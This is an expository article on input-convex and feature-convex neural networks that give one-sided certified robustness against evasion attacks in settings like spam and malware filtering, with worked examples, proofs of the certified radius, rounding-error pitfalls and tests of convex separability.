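# Input-Convex and Feature-Convex Networks for One-Sided Certified Robustness

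## One-sided attacks and what a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the label a classifier gives an input. Most certification methods treat every class alike. A one-sided, or asymmetric, certificate covers only the class whose members an attacker has reason to disguise, such as spam or malicious software. Classifiers built on convex functions, including input-convex and feature-convex neural networks, yield one-sided certificates with very little computation, because a convex function never falls below its tangent at the input.

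A spammer profits when a filter passes spam as legitimate mail, but gains nothing when a legitimate message goes to the junk folder, and usually cannot alter other people's messages anyway. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) models this asymmetry as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can alter only malicious inputs, and each feature it changes has a cost. It gains when a malicious input passes as innocent, loses when the classifier catches one, and is indifferent to how the classifier labels innocent inputs. Its best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the input past the classifier, and to make them only if they cost less than the deception is worth. Dalvi et al. note that a spammer will not change an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

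The changes can be as crude as adding words typical of legitimate email to spam, a tactic Lowd and Meek studied in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) lists other settings with the same one-sided structure, including malware detection, malicious network traffic filtering, hate speech removal and financial fraud detection. This structure depends on the attacker. Someone who wanted a rival's newsletters blocked would try to get legitimate email classified as spam, and a certificate for spam would not prevent that.

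### Why a proof, and not just a tougher filter

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term evasion attack for modifying an input to a deployed model. The modified input, called an adversarial example, resembles the original, but the model labels it differently. NIST traces adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004, nearly a decade before researchers found them for deep image classifiers. Real attackers use them too. NIST describes one case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Most used simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

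Defences against evasion have a poor record. Researchers test a new defence against the attacks they know, and then somebody devises a stronger attack. NIST cites one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented thirteen defences. A certificate avoids this cycle because it covers every change below the stated size, including changes nobody has thought of, and it holds even against an attacker who knows every weight in the model. NIST counts certified techniques and formal verification among the most promising directions, but notes that randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, tends to reduce accuracy and that formal verification requires heavy computation. The case for one-sided certificates is that a defender may avoid much of this lost accuracy and computation by forgoing guarantees for a class that nobody is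 trying to disguise.

Security researchers had already built narrower one-sided defences using monotonic classifiers, in which adding a feature to a file can never lower its malware score. An attacker who can only add features therefore cannot disguise a file that the classifier already detects as malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) continues this line of work. As Pfrommer and colleagues point out, the earlier defences deal only with additions. Defending against an attacker who can also alter existing content requires a more general measure of change.

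### Measuring a change

A classifier's input x is a list of numbers, such as word counts, pixel brightnesses, or the bytes of a file. An adversarial change is a second list δ of the same length, and the classifier receives the sum x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ. Three norms dominate the literature, and an input of two numbers is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the attacker raises the first number by 3 and lowers the second by 4, so that δ = (3, −4).

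| Norm | Rule | Size of (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | add up the changes, ignoring signs | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 4 |

The choice of norm reflects an assumption about the attacker. The ℓ1 norm suits an attacker who changes only a few features, but by a lot, while the ℓ∞ norm suits one who changes every pixel of an image slightly. In the 2004 game, the adversary's total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature, so if a unit of change costs the same for every feature, the ℓ1 norm of the change measures the total cost.

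The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. If each of a thousand features changes by 0.01, the total change has size 0.01 in ℓ∞, about 0.32 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. A certificate of radius 1 therefore means little unless the norm is given. For the same radius, the ℓ∞ guarantee is the strongest of the three.

### The score, the certified radius and the threshold

These classifiers choose between two classes by computing a real-valued score g(x) from the input x. A positive score means the protected class, which an attacker tries to disguise (Pfrommer and colleagues call it the "sensitive class"). A score of zero or less means the unprotected class, such as legitimate mail.

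For an input x with a positive score, r is a certified radius if g(x + δ) stays positive for every change δ whose size is less than r. In the 2004 game, r is a lower bound on how much the attacker must alter x to evade the classifier. The exact distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently may be much larger. The guarantee applies to one input at a time, and only to inputs the classifier flags. A legitimate message that the filter wrongly flags therefore gets a certificate, but spam that it misses without any alteration does not.

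A defender can enlarge the certified radii without improving the classifier by moving the threshold. Suppose the classifier flags an input whenever g(x) + τ is positive, where the defender chooses τ. A toy spam filter might read a single number x, the difference between a message's length and the average, and compute the score x² − 1. With τ = 0, the unprotected region runs from −1 to 1, so a spam message at x = 3 has to move a distance of 2 to enter it. With τ = 0.75, the region shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the same message has to move 2.5. But a legitimate message at x = 0.8, which used to pass, now goes to the junk folder. Once τ exceeds 1, the filter flags everything, which makes every radius infinite but the filter useless.

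Pfrommer and colleagues describe the same limit for classifiers in general. As τ goes to infinity, the classifier approaches a constant one, with infinite radii for the protected class and zero accuracy on the other. A reported radius is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate on the unprotected class.

To address this, they report certified accuracy and clean accuracy together. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of protected-class test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies out to r. Clean accuracy is ordinary accuracy on unaltered inputs, measured separately for each class. Plotting certified accuracy against both the radius and the gap between the two clean accuracies gives a surface, which they liken to the receiver operating characteristic, the standard curve of detections against false alarms. Computing the whole surface takes too much computation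 for most rival methods, so for comparisons they fix τ at the value where the two classes have equal clean accuracy. This makes for a fair comparison but may not suit a working filter. A mail provider that especially wants to avoid losing legitimate messages would choose a lower τ and accept smaller radii. Whatever its value, τ can be added to the score, so from here on g includes it and the dividing line is always zero.

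### Convex scores, and why only one class benefits

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. That is, g(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θg(x) + (1 − θ)g(y) for all inputs x and y and every θ between 0 and 1. With one input number, the graph is a single valley, possibly with kinks or flat stretches. The toy score x² − 1 is convex.

A sublevel set of a function is the set of inputs at which the function is at most some value. Every sublevel set of a convex function is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. If a convex score is at most zero at two inputs, the segment joining the corresponding points on its graph is also at most zero, and between those inputs the graph lies on or below that segment. So when the score is a convex function of the input, the unprotected class fills one convex region and the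 protected class occupies everything outside it. In the toy filter, that region is the interval from −1 to 1.

The second property is the source of the certificate. The graph of a convex function never falls below any of its tangents. Where the graph has a kink it has no single tangent, but there are still straight lines that touch it at the kink and lie nowhere above it, and the slope of such a line is a subgradient. The function |x|, for example, has a kink at zero, and every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient there. Kinks are the normal case in practice, since many neural networks are piecewise linear. If s is a subgradient at x, then for every other input y

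g(y) ≥ g(x) + s·(y − x).

Evaluating the score and its slope at x therefore gives a lower bound on the score everywhere. For the toy spam message at x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the tangent line towards the unprotected region reaches zero after a distance of 8/6, or about 1.33. The score cannot reach zero sooner than the tangent line does. The true distance is 2, so 1.33 is a valid but conservative certified radius.

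The same calculation fails for a legitimate message. At x = 0.5 the score is −0.75 and the slope is 1, so the tangent reaches zero after a distance of 0.75. But the curve bends upwards from its tangent and reaches zero at x = 1, after a distance of only 0.5, so a certificate of 0.75 would be false. Protecting this message requires an upper bound on the score, and the tangent to a convex function gives only a lower bound. The tangent-based guarantee therefore exists only for inputs with positive scores.

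With more than one input number, the slope becomes a list of numbers called the gradient, and how fast the score can fall depends on which changes the attacker may make. The dual norm of the gradient is the fastest the score can fall per unit of change, measured in the chosen norm. If the gradient is (3, 1), an attacker with one unit of ℓ1 change has the most effect by putting it all into the first number, which gives 3, the gradient's largest entry. One unit of ℓ∞ change lets the attacker move both numbers by 1, which gives 4, the sum of the entries. The dual of ℓ1 is therefore ℓ∞, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, while ℓ2 is its own dual and gives √10, about 3.16. With a single input number, all three equal the steepness of the slope. The certified radius is the score divided by the dual norm of its gradient, as in 8 over 6 above.

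Some classifiers first pass the input through a feature map φ, a fixed or learned transformation, and apply the convex function to φ(x). The certificate also requires the Lipschitz constant of φ, the largest factor by which φ can magnify the distance between two inputs in the stated norm. For a function of one number, this is the steepest slope on its graph. For example, |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, while x² has none because its graph keeps getting steeper.

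### Origins

*Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2017) introduced these networks as a way to make predictions by optimisation, not as a defence. Such a network assigns a number to each pairing of a known input with a candidate output, and the prediction is the candidate with the lowest number. With an ordinary deep network, the search for that candidate can get stuck in a local minimum. If the network is convex in the candidate, searching downhill leads to the global minimum. Amos and colleagues applied the idea to attaching several labels to one item, filling in missing parts of images and choosing actions in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. They ensured convexity by restricting the signs of some weights and the choice of activation functions. "Input" in the name means that the network is convex in its inputs, not its weights, so training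 it remains a nonconvex problem.

In 2023, Samuel Pfrommer, Brendon Anderson, Julien Piet and Somayeh Sojoudi, at the University of California, Berkeley, defined the asymmetric robustness certification problem and proposed feature-convex networks to address it. They used convexity to get a lower bound on the score and did not need to minimise the network's output. Because an attacker may alter any part of the input, the score must be convex in everything the convex network receives, whereas many of the 2017 applications needed convexity in only some of the inputs.

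Other papers use "asymmetric" in senses that don't involve singling out a class for protection. In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (2022), Li, Ji and colleagues use it for limits on change that differ by direction around an input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses it for random noise whose strength varies from one feature to the next.

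## Computing the certified radius from one gradient

For a score that is convex in the input itself, the certified radius at an input x is

r(x) = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖∗

where ∇g(x) is the gradient of the score and the star marks the dual norm. The formula needs a positive score and a nonzero gradient. Pfrommer and colleagues proved it for every ℓp norm, in a slightly more general form that also divides by the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, if there is one. The radius grows with the score and shrinks as the score becomes more sensitive to the input. Multiplying the score by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because the gradient grows tenfold too.

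A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1) − 1

ReLU, a common activation function, returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. At the input (1, 3), the two ReLUs return 3 and 1, so the score is 3. Both outputs are positive, so near this input g equals 2x1 + x2 − 2, and its gradient is (2, 1).

### The proof

Let s be the gradient at x, or any subgradient if x lies on a kink, and let δ be a change smaller than r(x). Three inequalities show that the score stays positive:

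1. g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + s·δ, by the tangent inequality.
2. s·δ ≥ −‖s‖∗‖δ‖, by Hölder's inequality.
3. ‖s‖∗‖δ‖ < g(x), because ‖δ‖ < g(x)/‖s‖∗.

Together they give g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − ‖s‖∗‖δ‖ > 0.

The tangent inequality is the only step that uses convexity. It holds for δ of any size, so the certificate has no error term and does not require δ to be small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate.

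By Hölder's inequality, |s·δ| is at most the dual norm of s times the norm of δ. For ℓ1, each term of s·δ is at most the largest absolute entry of s times the size of the corresponding change, so the sum is at most that largest entry times the total change. For ℓ∞, the bound is the largest change times the sum of the absolute entries of s. For ℓ2, it is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

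The certificate covers changes strictly smaller than r, because at a distance of exactly r the score can be zero, and the classifier assigns a score of zero to the unprotected class.

### The half-space behind the tangent

The inputs y where the tangent is at most zero, g(x) + s·(y − x) ≤ 0, form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Every unprotected input lies in this half-space, because its score is at most zero and the tangent is never higher than the score. Optimisation algorithms use the same fact to search for a point where a convex function is at most zero. In the Stanford lecture slides *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, Boyd calls the boundary a deep cut because it lets the algorithm discard the current point and a margin around it.

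The certified radius is the distance from x to this half-space. For ℓ2, *On subgradient projectors* (Bauschke, Wang and colleagues, 2014) gives the nearest point of the half-space as x − (g(x)/‖s‖²)s, at distance g(x)/‖s‖ from x. Moving to that point is the basic step in Polyak's method for finding a point in a convex region, so the certified radius is the length of one such step.

In the example, the half-space is 2y1 + y2 ≤ 2. The unprotected region is smaller because its inputs must also satisfy y1 + y2 ≤ 2 and y1 ≤ 1. The radius is conservative whenever the half-space's nearest point to the input lies outside the unprotected region.

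The gap between the certified radius and the true distance depends on the shape of the score as well as on the boundary between the classes. The toy spam filter with score x² − 1 gave a message at x = 3 a radius of 1.33, when the true distance was 2, because the score gets steeper away from the boundary. The score |x| − 1 flags exactly the same messages, but at x = 3 it has value 2 and slope 1, so its radius is 2. Bauschke and colleagues show that if the score is the ℓ2 distance to the unprotected region, the step lands exactly on the region, and if the score is that distance raised to the power p, the step covers only 1/p of the way. Squaring the distance therefore halves every ℓ2 radius without changing any predictions.

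### The calculation in steps

1. Run the network forward on x to get the score g(x). If it is zero or negative, stop, because there is no certificate.
2. Run backpropagation from the score to the input to get the gradient s. Training uses the same routine to differentiate with respect to the weights.
3. For each norm of interest, divide g(x) by the dual norm of s.

For the example at (1, 3), the results are as follows.

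| Norm of the change | Dual norm of (2, 1) | Certified radius | A nearest point of the half-space | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest entry, 2 | 1.5 | (−0.5, 3) | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | √5, about 2.24 | 1.34 | (−0.2, 2.4) | 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | sum of entries, 3 | 1 | (0, 2) | 0 |

The ℓ∞ radius cannot be improved, since lowering both numbers by 1 brings the score to zero. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are conservative because x1 turns negative on the way to their nearest points. The ReLU that depends on x1 then outputs zero, and the score falls more slowly than the tangent.

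The radius is in the same units as the network's input. If the software divides pixel values by 255 before the first layer, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 corresponds to about 25 brightness levels.

Backpropagation is guaranteed to return a valid subgradient only because of how a convex network is built. Boyd proves the rule behind this guarantee in *Subgradients*. The rule applies when a convex function that is nondecreasing in each argument takes the outputs of other convex functions as its inputs. Multiplying each inner function's subgradient by the matching entry of the outer function's subgradient, then summing the results, gives a subgradient of the whole. Backpropagation does this calculation layer by layer, and the sign restrictions on the weights ensure that each layer meets the rule's conditions.

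### What the choice of norm does

The same gradient can be used to compute the certified radius in any norm because the tangent does not depend on the norm. The norm enters the proof only through Hölder's inequality. Changing the norm changes the distance to the half-space but not the half-space itself. A defender can therefore train one network and decide later which norm to report.

A method that certifies only one norm has to convert its radius to cover another. Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing it by the square root of the number of inputs, or about 55 for a 32×32 colour image. Computing the ℓ∞ radius directly from the same gradient never gives a smaller radius than this conversion, and usually gives a larger one.

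For any gradient, the ℓ1 radius is at least as large as the ℓ2 radius, which is at least as large as the ℓ∞ radius. The gap between them depends on how many features affect the score. Suppose the score is 1 and depends on the average of 100 features, so each entry of the gradient is 0.01. The radii are then 100 in ℓ1, 10 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. With 10,000 features, each entry falls to 0.0001, and the radii become 10,000, 100 and 1.

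Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that their method probably gains most in ℓ1 because a classifier relies less on any single pixel as images get larger, so the largest entry of the gradient shrinks. They add that the ℓ∞ radius suffers because its formula divides by the sum of all the entries, which grows with the input. But smaller entries also reduce that sum. In the averaging example, the entries shrink exactly as fast as their number grows, so the ℓ∞ radius stays at 1. It falls only if the entries shrink more slowly than that. If they stayed at 0.01 with 10,000 features, the ℓ1 radius would remain at 100 while the ℓ∞ radius would drop to 0.01.

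The same gradient can also be used to compute a certificate when no standard norm describes the attacker's costs. In the 2004 spam game, each feature has its own cost. If changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ, the dual norm becomes the largest value of |sᵢ|/cᵢ. Suppose a unit of change in the two-input example costs 4 for x1 and 1 for x2. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, so evading the classifier from (1, 3) costs at least 3.

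An attacker who can only increase features cannot push the score below 3. The gradient (2, 1) has no negative entries, so no increase can lower the tangent, and the score stays at or above it. Monotonic malware detectors guarantee this for every file by design. With a convex score, the gradient at one input is enough to prove it for that input.

### Kinks and zero gradients

A ReLU network can have a kink wherever the argument of some ReLU is zero. Every subgradient there gives a valid radius, but some give larger radii. At (0, 3) the example's score is 1, and the argument of ReLU(x1) is zero. A ReLU at zero can have any slope from 0 to 1, so the subgradients run from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The subgradient (1, 1) gives an ℓ1 radius of 1, while (2, 1) gives 0.5.

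Software makes this choice without notifying the user. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that PyTorch, TensorFlow and Jax all use a slope of 0. That slope gives the larger radius here, but not always. If the example had ReLU(−x1) in place of ReLU(x1), a slope of 0 would give the gradient (1, 1) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, while a slope of 1 would give (0, 1) and a radius of 1.

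In exact arithmetic, the probability of hitting a kink by chance is zero, but rounding makes it much more common. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network and ran each on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 40% of the sets gave a gradient somewhere in the dataset that depended on the slope chosen at zero. In 64-bit arithmetic none did, and in 16-bit arithmetic all did. These gradients were with respect to the weights, but they depended on the chosen slope for the same reason, which is that a ReLU's argument was exactly zero.

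A defender who wants the largest radius at a kink can compute all the subgradients. *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Liu, Hu and Peng, 2026) shows how to do this from the values of a single forward pass. In the backward calculation, a ReLU with a negative argument gets a multiplier of zero, one with a positive argument gets the largest multiplier that the later layers allow, and one with an argument of exactly zero can get any multiplier in between. The paper uses the subgradients to minimise a network's output reliably, but a defender could also search them for the one with the smallest dual norm, which gives the largest radius. The search would be small because only the ReLUs at zero leave any choice.

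The computed radius also depends on how the function is coded. Bertoin and colleagues point out that adding a multiple of ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x, which is always zero, can make the software report any slope at x = 0. For example, the convex score x + ReLU(x) + 1 is 1 at x = 0 and reaches zero at x = −1. Its valid slopes at 0 run from 1 to 2. Adding −0.5 times the extra term leaves the function unchanged, but the reported slope becomes 0.5 and the computed radius becomes 2, twice the true distance. The extra term subtracts one ReLU from another, which breaks Boyd's composition rule even though the total is still convex. A network that keeps to the sign restrictions avoids this error.

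A zero gradient would make the formula divide by zero. As Pfrommer and colleagues note, the gradient can be zero at a positive score only if the classifier flags every input. If s = 0, the tangent is flat, so the score is at least g(x) everywhere and the true radius is infinite. In the two-input example, the gradient is zero at (−1, −1), but the score there is −1, so there is nothing to certify. If a program reports a zero gradient at a positive score, then either the classifier flags every input, rounding has reduced a nonzero value to zero, or the score is not convex.

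### Scores that are not convex

The formula returns a number for any differentiable network, so the number alone doesn't show whether it is a valid certificate. One weight with the wrong sign can invalidate it. The score ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(−x1) is also 3 at (1, 3), and its gradient there is (1, 1), so the formula gives an ℓ1 radius of 3. But the score is zero at (−1, 3), which is only an ℓ1 distance of 2 away.

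For general networks, the quotient is only an estimate. The 2024 textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* notes that a nonconvex function may not have a subgradient. *Concave Certificates* (2026) compares several bounds on how much input noise can raise a model's error and describes the gradient-based one as a first-order estimate that can fall above or below the true risk.

Many two-class networks compute one output per class and pick the larger. This design breaks convexity even when both outputs are convex, because the decision depends on their difference, and the difference of two convex functions is in general neither convex nor concave. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore use a single convex output.

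### Rounding error

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested this assumption on linear classifiers, for which the score divided by the norm of its gradient is the exact ℓ2 radius. They searched floating-point inputs near the edge of the computed radius for ones that changed the label. Against random classifiers with up to 100 features, the attack's success rate levelled off at around 50% when they measured the size of the perturbation with ordinary floating-point code. It was around 5% when they required the perturbation's true size to be within the radius.

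The errors they exploited were often tiny, in one case in the thirteenth decimal place. Subtracting a small constant from every radius would still not be sound, because the error grows with the number of features and the size of the numbers, and reached about 1,000 in a case they constructed. They instead propose interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every quantity and rounds them outwards, so that the defender can report the lower bound on the radius. With this change, the attacks on random linear classifiers no longer succeeded.

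Even when the division is done carefully, rounding can still affect the deployed network's answer on the altered input. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that does its own calculations exactly. For three normally trained image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and found none in a search at the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3.

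The result was different when Murray manipulated the weights, adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and cancelling it in the output layer. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. The certifier of Tobler and colleagues uses Lipschitz constants, but an input-convex network can have any biases, so the same manipulation would leave it convex and its certificates open to the same errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) built networks that behave differently depending on the precision and order in which a machine adds numbers. Rounding is thus a minor concern for a defender who trains the network and uses ordinary radii, but a serious one for a defender who gets the weights from someone untrusted.

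### Why the formula fails for the unprotected class

As the toy spam filter showed, certifying an unprotected input requires an upper bound on the score, and the tangent gives only a lower bound. In the two-input example, the score at (0.5, 0) is −0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0), so dividing the size of the score by the gradient's dual norm would give a radius of 0.5 in every norm. But raising both inputs by 0.35, an ℓ∞ change well inside that radius, switches on the other ReLU and brings the score to 0.05, so the classifier flags the input.

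A better choice of slope cannot fix this. A certificate for the unprotected class would need a supergradient, which Boyd defines as the slope of a plane that touches a function and lies nowhere below it. A convex function that is not a plane rises above any plane in some direction, so it has no supergradient anywhere. Only a linear score, whose graph is its own tangent, gives closed-form radii to both classes. For any other convex score, certifying the unprotected class requires separate information about how fast the score can rise, such as a Lipschitz constant. Getting the tangent-based certificate for that class requires training a new network with the classes swapped, and the data may not suit a convex boundary that curves the opposite way.

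## Choosing the protected class and testing whether the data allow it

Swapping the protected and unprotected classes changes which one has to fit inside a convex region, and a dataset may allow one choice but not the other. Pfrommer and colleagues define the condition for an ordered pair of classes, with the protected class first. The pair is convexly separable if some closed convex set (one that includes its boundary) contains every unprotected example and no protected one.

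Their example is a cluster of points inside a ring. Suppose the cluster lies within distance 1 of the origin and the ring lies at distance 3. If the ring is the protected class, a disc of radius 2 around the origin contains the whole cluster and none of the ring, so the distance from the origin minus 2 is a suitable convex score. If the cluster is the protected class, the convex region has to contain the ring, including the points (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Because the region is convex, it also contains their midpoint (0, 0), the centre of the cluster. No input-convex classifier, however large, can therefore get both classes right when the cluster is protected, although adding suitable features can make this possible.

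In security applications, the attacker's goal usually determines which class needs protection. The method works best when legitimate behaviour is fairly uniform and attacks differ from it in many directions, like a ring around a cluster, and works poorly in the reverse case, when varied legitimate behaviour surrounds a group of similar attacks.

### What the unprotected region can look like

Pfrommer and colleagues prove two results that together describe every region an input-convex classifier can produce. The first is that the unprotected region is convex and closed. It is convex because it is a sublevel set of the score, which is a convex function. A convex function that is finite everywhere is also continuous, so if the score is at most zero along a convergent sequence of inputs, it is at most zero at the limit, and the region is therefore closed.

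The second result is the converse, that every nonempty closed convex set is the unprotected region of some input-convex classifier. The proof uses the ℓ2 distance from an input to the set as the score. This distance is zero inside the set and positive outside it, so the proof only has to show that the distance is convex. For any two inputs, the midpoint of their nearest points in the set is also in the set, because the set is convex, and that point's distance from the midpoint of the inputs is at most the average of the inputs' distances to the set. The same argument works for any other point between the inputs.

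Requiring a convex score therefore restricts only the shape of the unprotected region, which must be a single piece with no holes or dents. Suppose a spam filter uses only message length, and legitimate mail consists of personal notes of about 100 words and newsletters of about 1,000. If spam is about 400 words long, any interval that contains both kinds of legitimate mail also contains the spam, so the filter must either miss the spam or flag one of the legitimate groups. Spam can form any number of separate groups outside the convex region.

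Adding a second feature may make the filter work. If spam also contains far more links than either kind of legitimate mail, it no longer lies between the two groups. Each extra feature is another dimension along which protected examples can fall outside the space between unprotected ones, so the restriction matters less for inputs with many features.

Researchers had noticed the asymmetry before anyone used it for certificates. In *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine* (2014), Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues trained classifiers whose score is the largest of K linear functions. The negative class lies inside a polytope, a convex region with flat faces, and each face can cut off a different cluster of positive examples. The researchers point out that the labels are interchangeable only when there is one face, which makes the classifier linear. To treat the classes alike, they trained one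 polytope around each class and subtracted one score from the other. They used this two-sided version in their experiments, including one on detecting malicious web addresses with 1.1 million training examples. It loses the tangent-based certificate because its score is a difference of convex functions.

### Testing a dataset

With a finite dataset, a defender can check convex separability before training. The convex hull of the unprotected examples is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The hull is closed and convex, and any convex set that contains the examples also contains the hull. The classes are therefore convexly separable exactly when no protected example lies in the hull.

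The test is to try to rebuild each protected example x as a weighted average of the unprotected examples y₁, …, y_N:

minimise ‖x − (α₁y₁ + … + α_N y_N)‖₂ subject to αⱼ ≥ 0 for every j, and α₁ + … + α_N = 1.

Minimising the square of this distance gives the same weights and makes the problem a quadratic program, which solvers handle reliably. If the minimum distance is zero, x lies in the hull, and no input-convex classifier can flag it without also flagging some unprotected example. If the minimum distance is positive, x lies that far outside the hull.

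Suppose the unprotected examples are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), whose convex hull is a triangle. A protected example at (1, 1) fails the test because it is a weighted average of the three corners, with weights ½, ¼ and ¼. A protected example at (3, 3) passes because it lies outside the triangle. Its best reconstruction is (2, 2), the midpoint of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the error is √2, or about 1.41.

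Each solved program also supplies a piece of a classifier. The plane through the best reconstruction, perpendicular to the line from there to x, has x on one side and every unprotected example on the other side or on the plane. For (3, 3) this plane is the line x₁ + x₂ = 4. If every protected example passes, the defender can measure an input's signed distance from each plane, positive on the protected side, and take the largest as the score. This score is convex, positive at every protected example and at most zero at every unprotected one. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) proves that an input-convex network can reproduce a maximum of this kind exactly, so such a network can separate the two classes. Pfrommer and colleagues reach the same conclusion by approximating the distance score from below with networks, which shows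 that an input-convex ReLU network can perfectly fit any finite, convexly separable dataset.

When the test fails, the share of protected examples inside the hull is the minimum share that the classifier must miss to avoid all false alarms on the training data. The weights identify the unprotected examples responsible, which may be few. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) reports a related calculation in which the point in the training data's hull nearest to one photograph was a weighted average of only 26 training images. A single mislabelled example far from the others can enlarge the hull considerably, so the responsible examples are worth inspecting before giving up on the method.

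Yousefzadeh notes that to check whether an example lies outside the other class's convex hull, it is enough to search for a plane that separates the example from that class. The quadratic program takes more computation but also gives the distance to the hull.

### Cats, dogs and a ceiling on the radius

Pfrommer and colleagues ran the reconstruction test on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs. Each class has 5,000 training images, and each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. They tried to rebuild each cat image from all the dog images, and each dog image from all the cat images. None of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, so the training images are convexly separable in both directions.

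No image came close either. The smallest ℓ1 error was above 52, which implies an ℓ2 error of at least 0.94 with 3,072 inputs. A cat that the paper presents as typical had an ℓ2 error of 6.65. Yousefzadeh's measurements on the whole CIFAR-10 training set, converted here from a pixel scale of 0 to 255, help show how large these errors are.

| Distance in ℓ2, pixels from 0 to 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Closest pair of training images | 2.7 |
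| Typical cat to the hull of the dogs | 6.65 |
| Average pair of training images | 19 |
| Farthest pair of training images | 53 |

A change of size 6.65 spread evenly over the image would alter every number by 0.12, or about 31 of the 255 brightness levels.

This distance is also an upper bound on the certified radius. Suppose an input-convex classifier that protects cats labels every training dog correctly. Its unprotected region is convex and contains all the dogs, so it also contains their hull, including the best reconstruction of the cat. Moving the cat by 6.65 turns it into that reconstruction, which the classifier labels as a dog, so no valid ℓ2 radius for that cat can exceed 6.65. The bound holds for any network size and training method. The score built from the planes has a slope of length 1, and its value at each protected training example equals the distance to the hull, so its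 closed-form radius reaches the bound for all of these examples at once.

The same reconstruction had an error of 294.57 in ℓ1 and 0.38 in ℓ∞, so the cat's radii in those norms cannot exceed these values. These limits may be loose, because the program minimises only the ℓ2 error and another weighted average of dogs could be closer in ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

This ceiling is partly due to convexity. A classifier with an unrestricted boundary has to put only the dogs themselves in the unprotected region, not blends of them. Its ceiling is the distance to the nearest dog, which is never smaller than the distance to their convex hull and is usually larger.

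A classifier can exceed the ceiling if it mislabels some of the training dogs, as happens when the defender raises the threshold τ. Each new dog that the classifier must get right can only enlarge the hull and lower the ceilings. This includes the shifted and mirrored copies that developers often add during training. Pfrommer and colleagues left these copies out of the test.

### Does high dimension explain the result?

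To explain why the photographs pass, Pfrommer and colleagues turn to random data. Suppose there are M protected and N unprotected examples, each a list of d numbers drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1. They prove that the probability P that the classes are convexly separable satisfies

P ≥ 1 − (1 − M!N!/(M+N)!)^d

and that P = 1 when d ≥ M + N.

The certainty in the second part comes from linear algebra. When there are at least as many coordinates as examples, random examples are linearly independent with probability 1. Some linear function then equals 1 at every protected example and −1 at every unprotected one, so a flat boundary separates the two classes.

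The bound in the first part comes from considering one coordinate at a time. If every protected example has a smaller value in some coordinate than every unprotected example, that coordinate alone separates the classes. All (M+N)! orderings are equally likely, and M!N! of them put the protected examples first, so a given coordinate separates the classes in this way with probability M!N!/(M+N)!. The coordinates are independent, so the chance that all d of them fail is (1 − M!N!/(M+N)!)^d.

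With two examples per class and ten coordinates, the fraction is 2!2!/4! = 1/6 and the bound is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 0.84. The true probability is higher because the proof covers only one way to separate the classes. A coordinate also separates them if the unprotected values are all below the protected ones, or all between two neighboring protected values. Counting these cases raises the bound to 0.999.

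The bound collapses as the number of examples grows.

| Examples in each class | Coordinates | Lower bound on P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 3,072 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 3,072 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 3,072 | about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁰⁵ |

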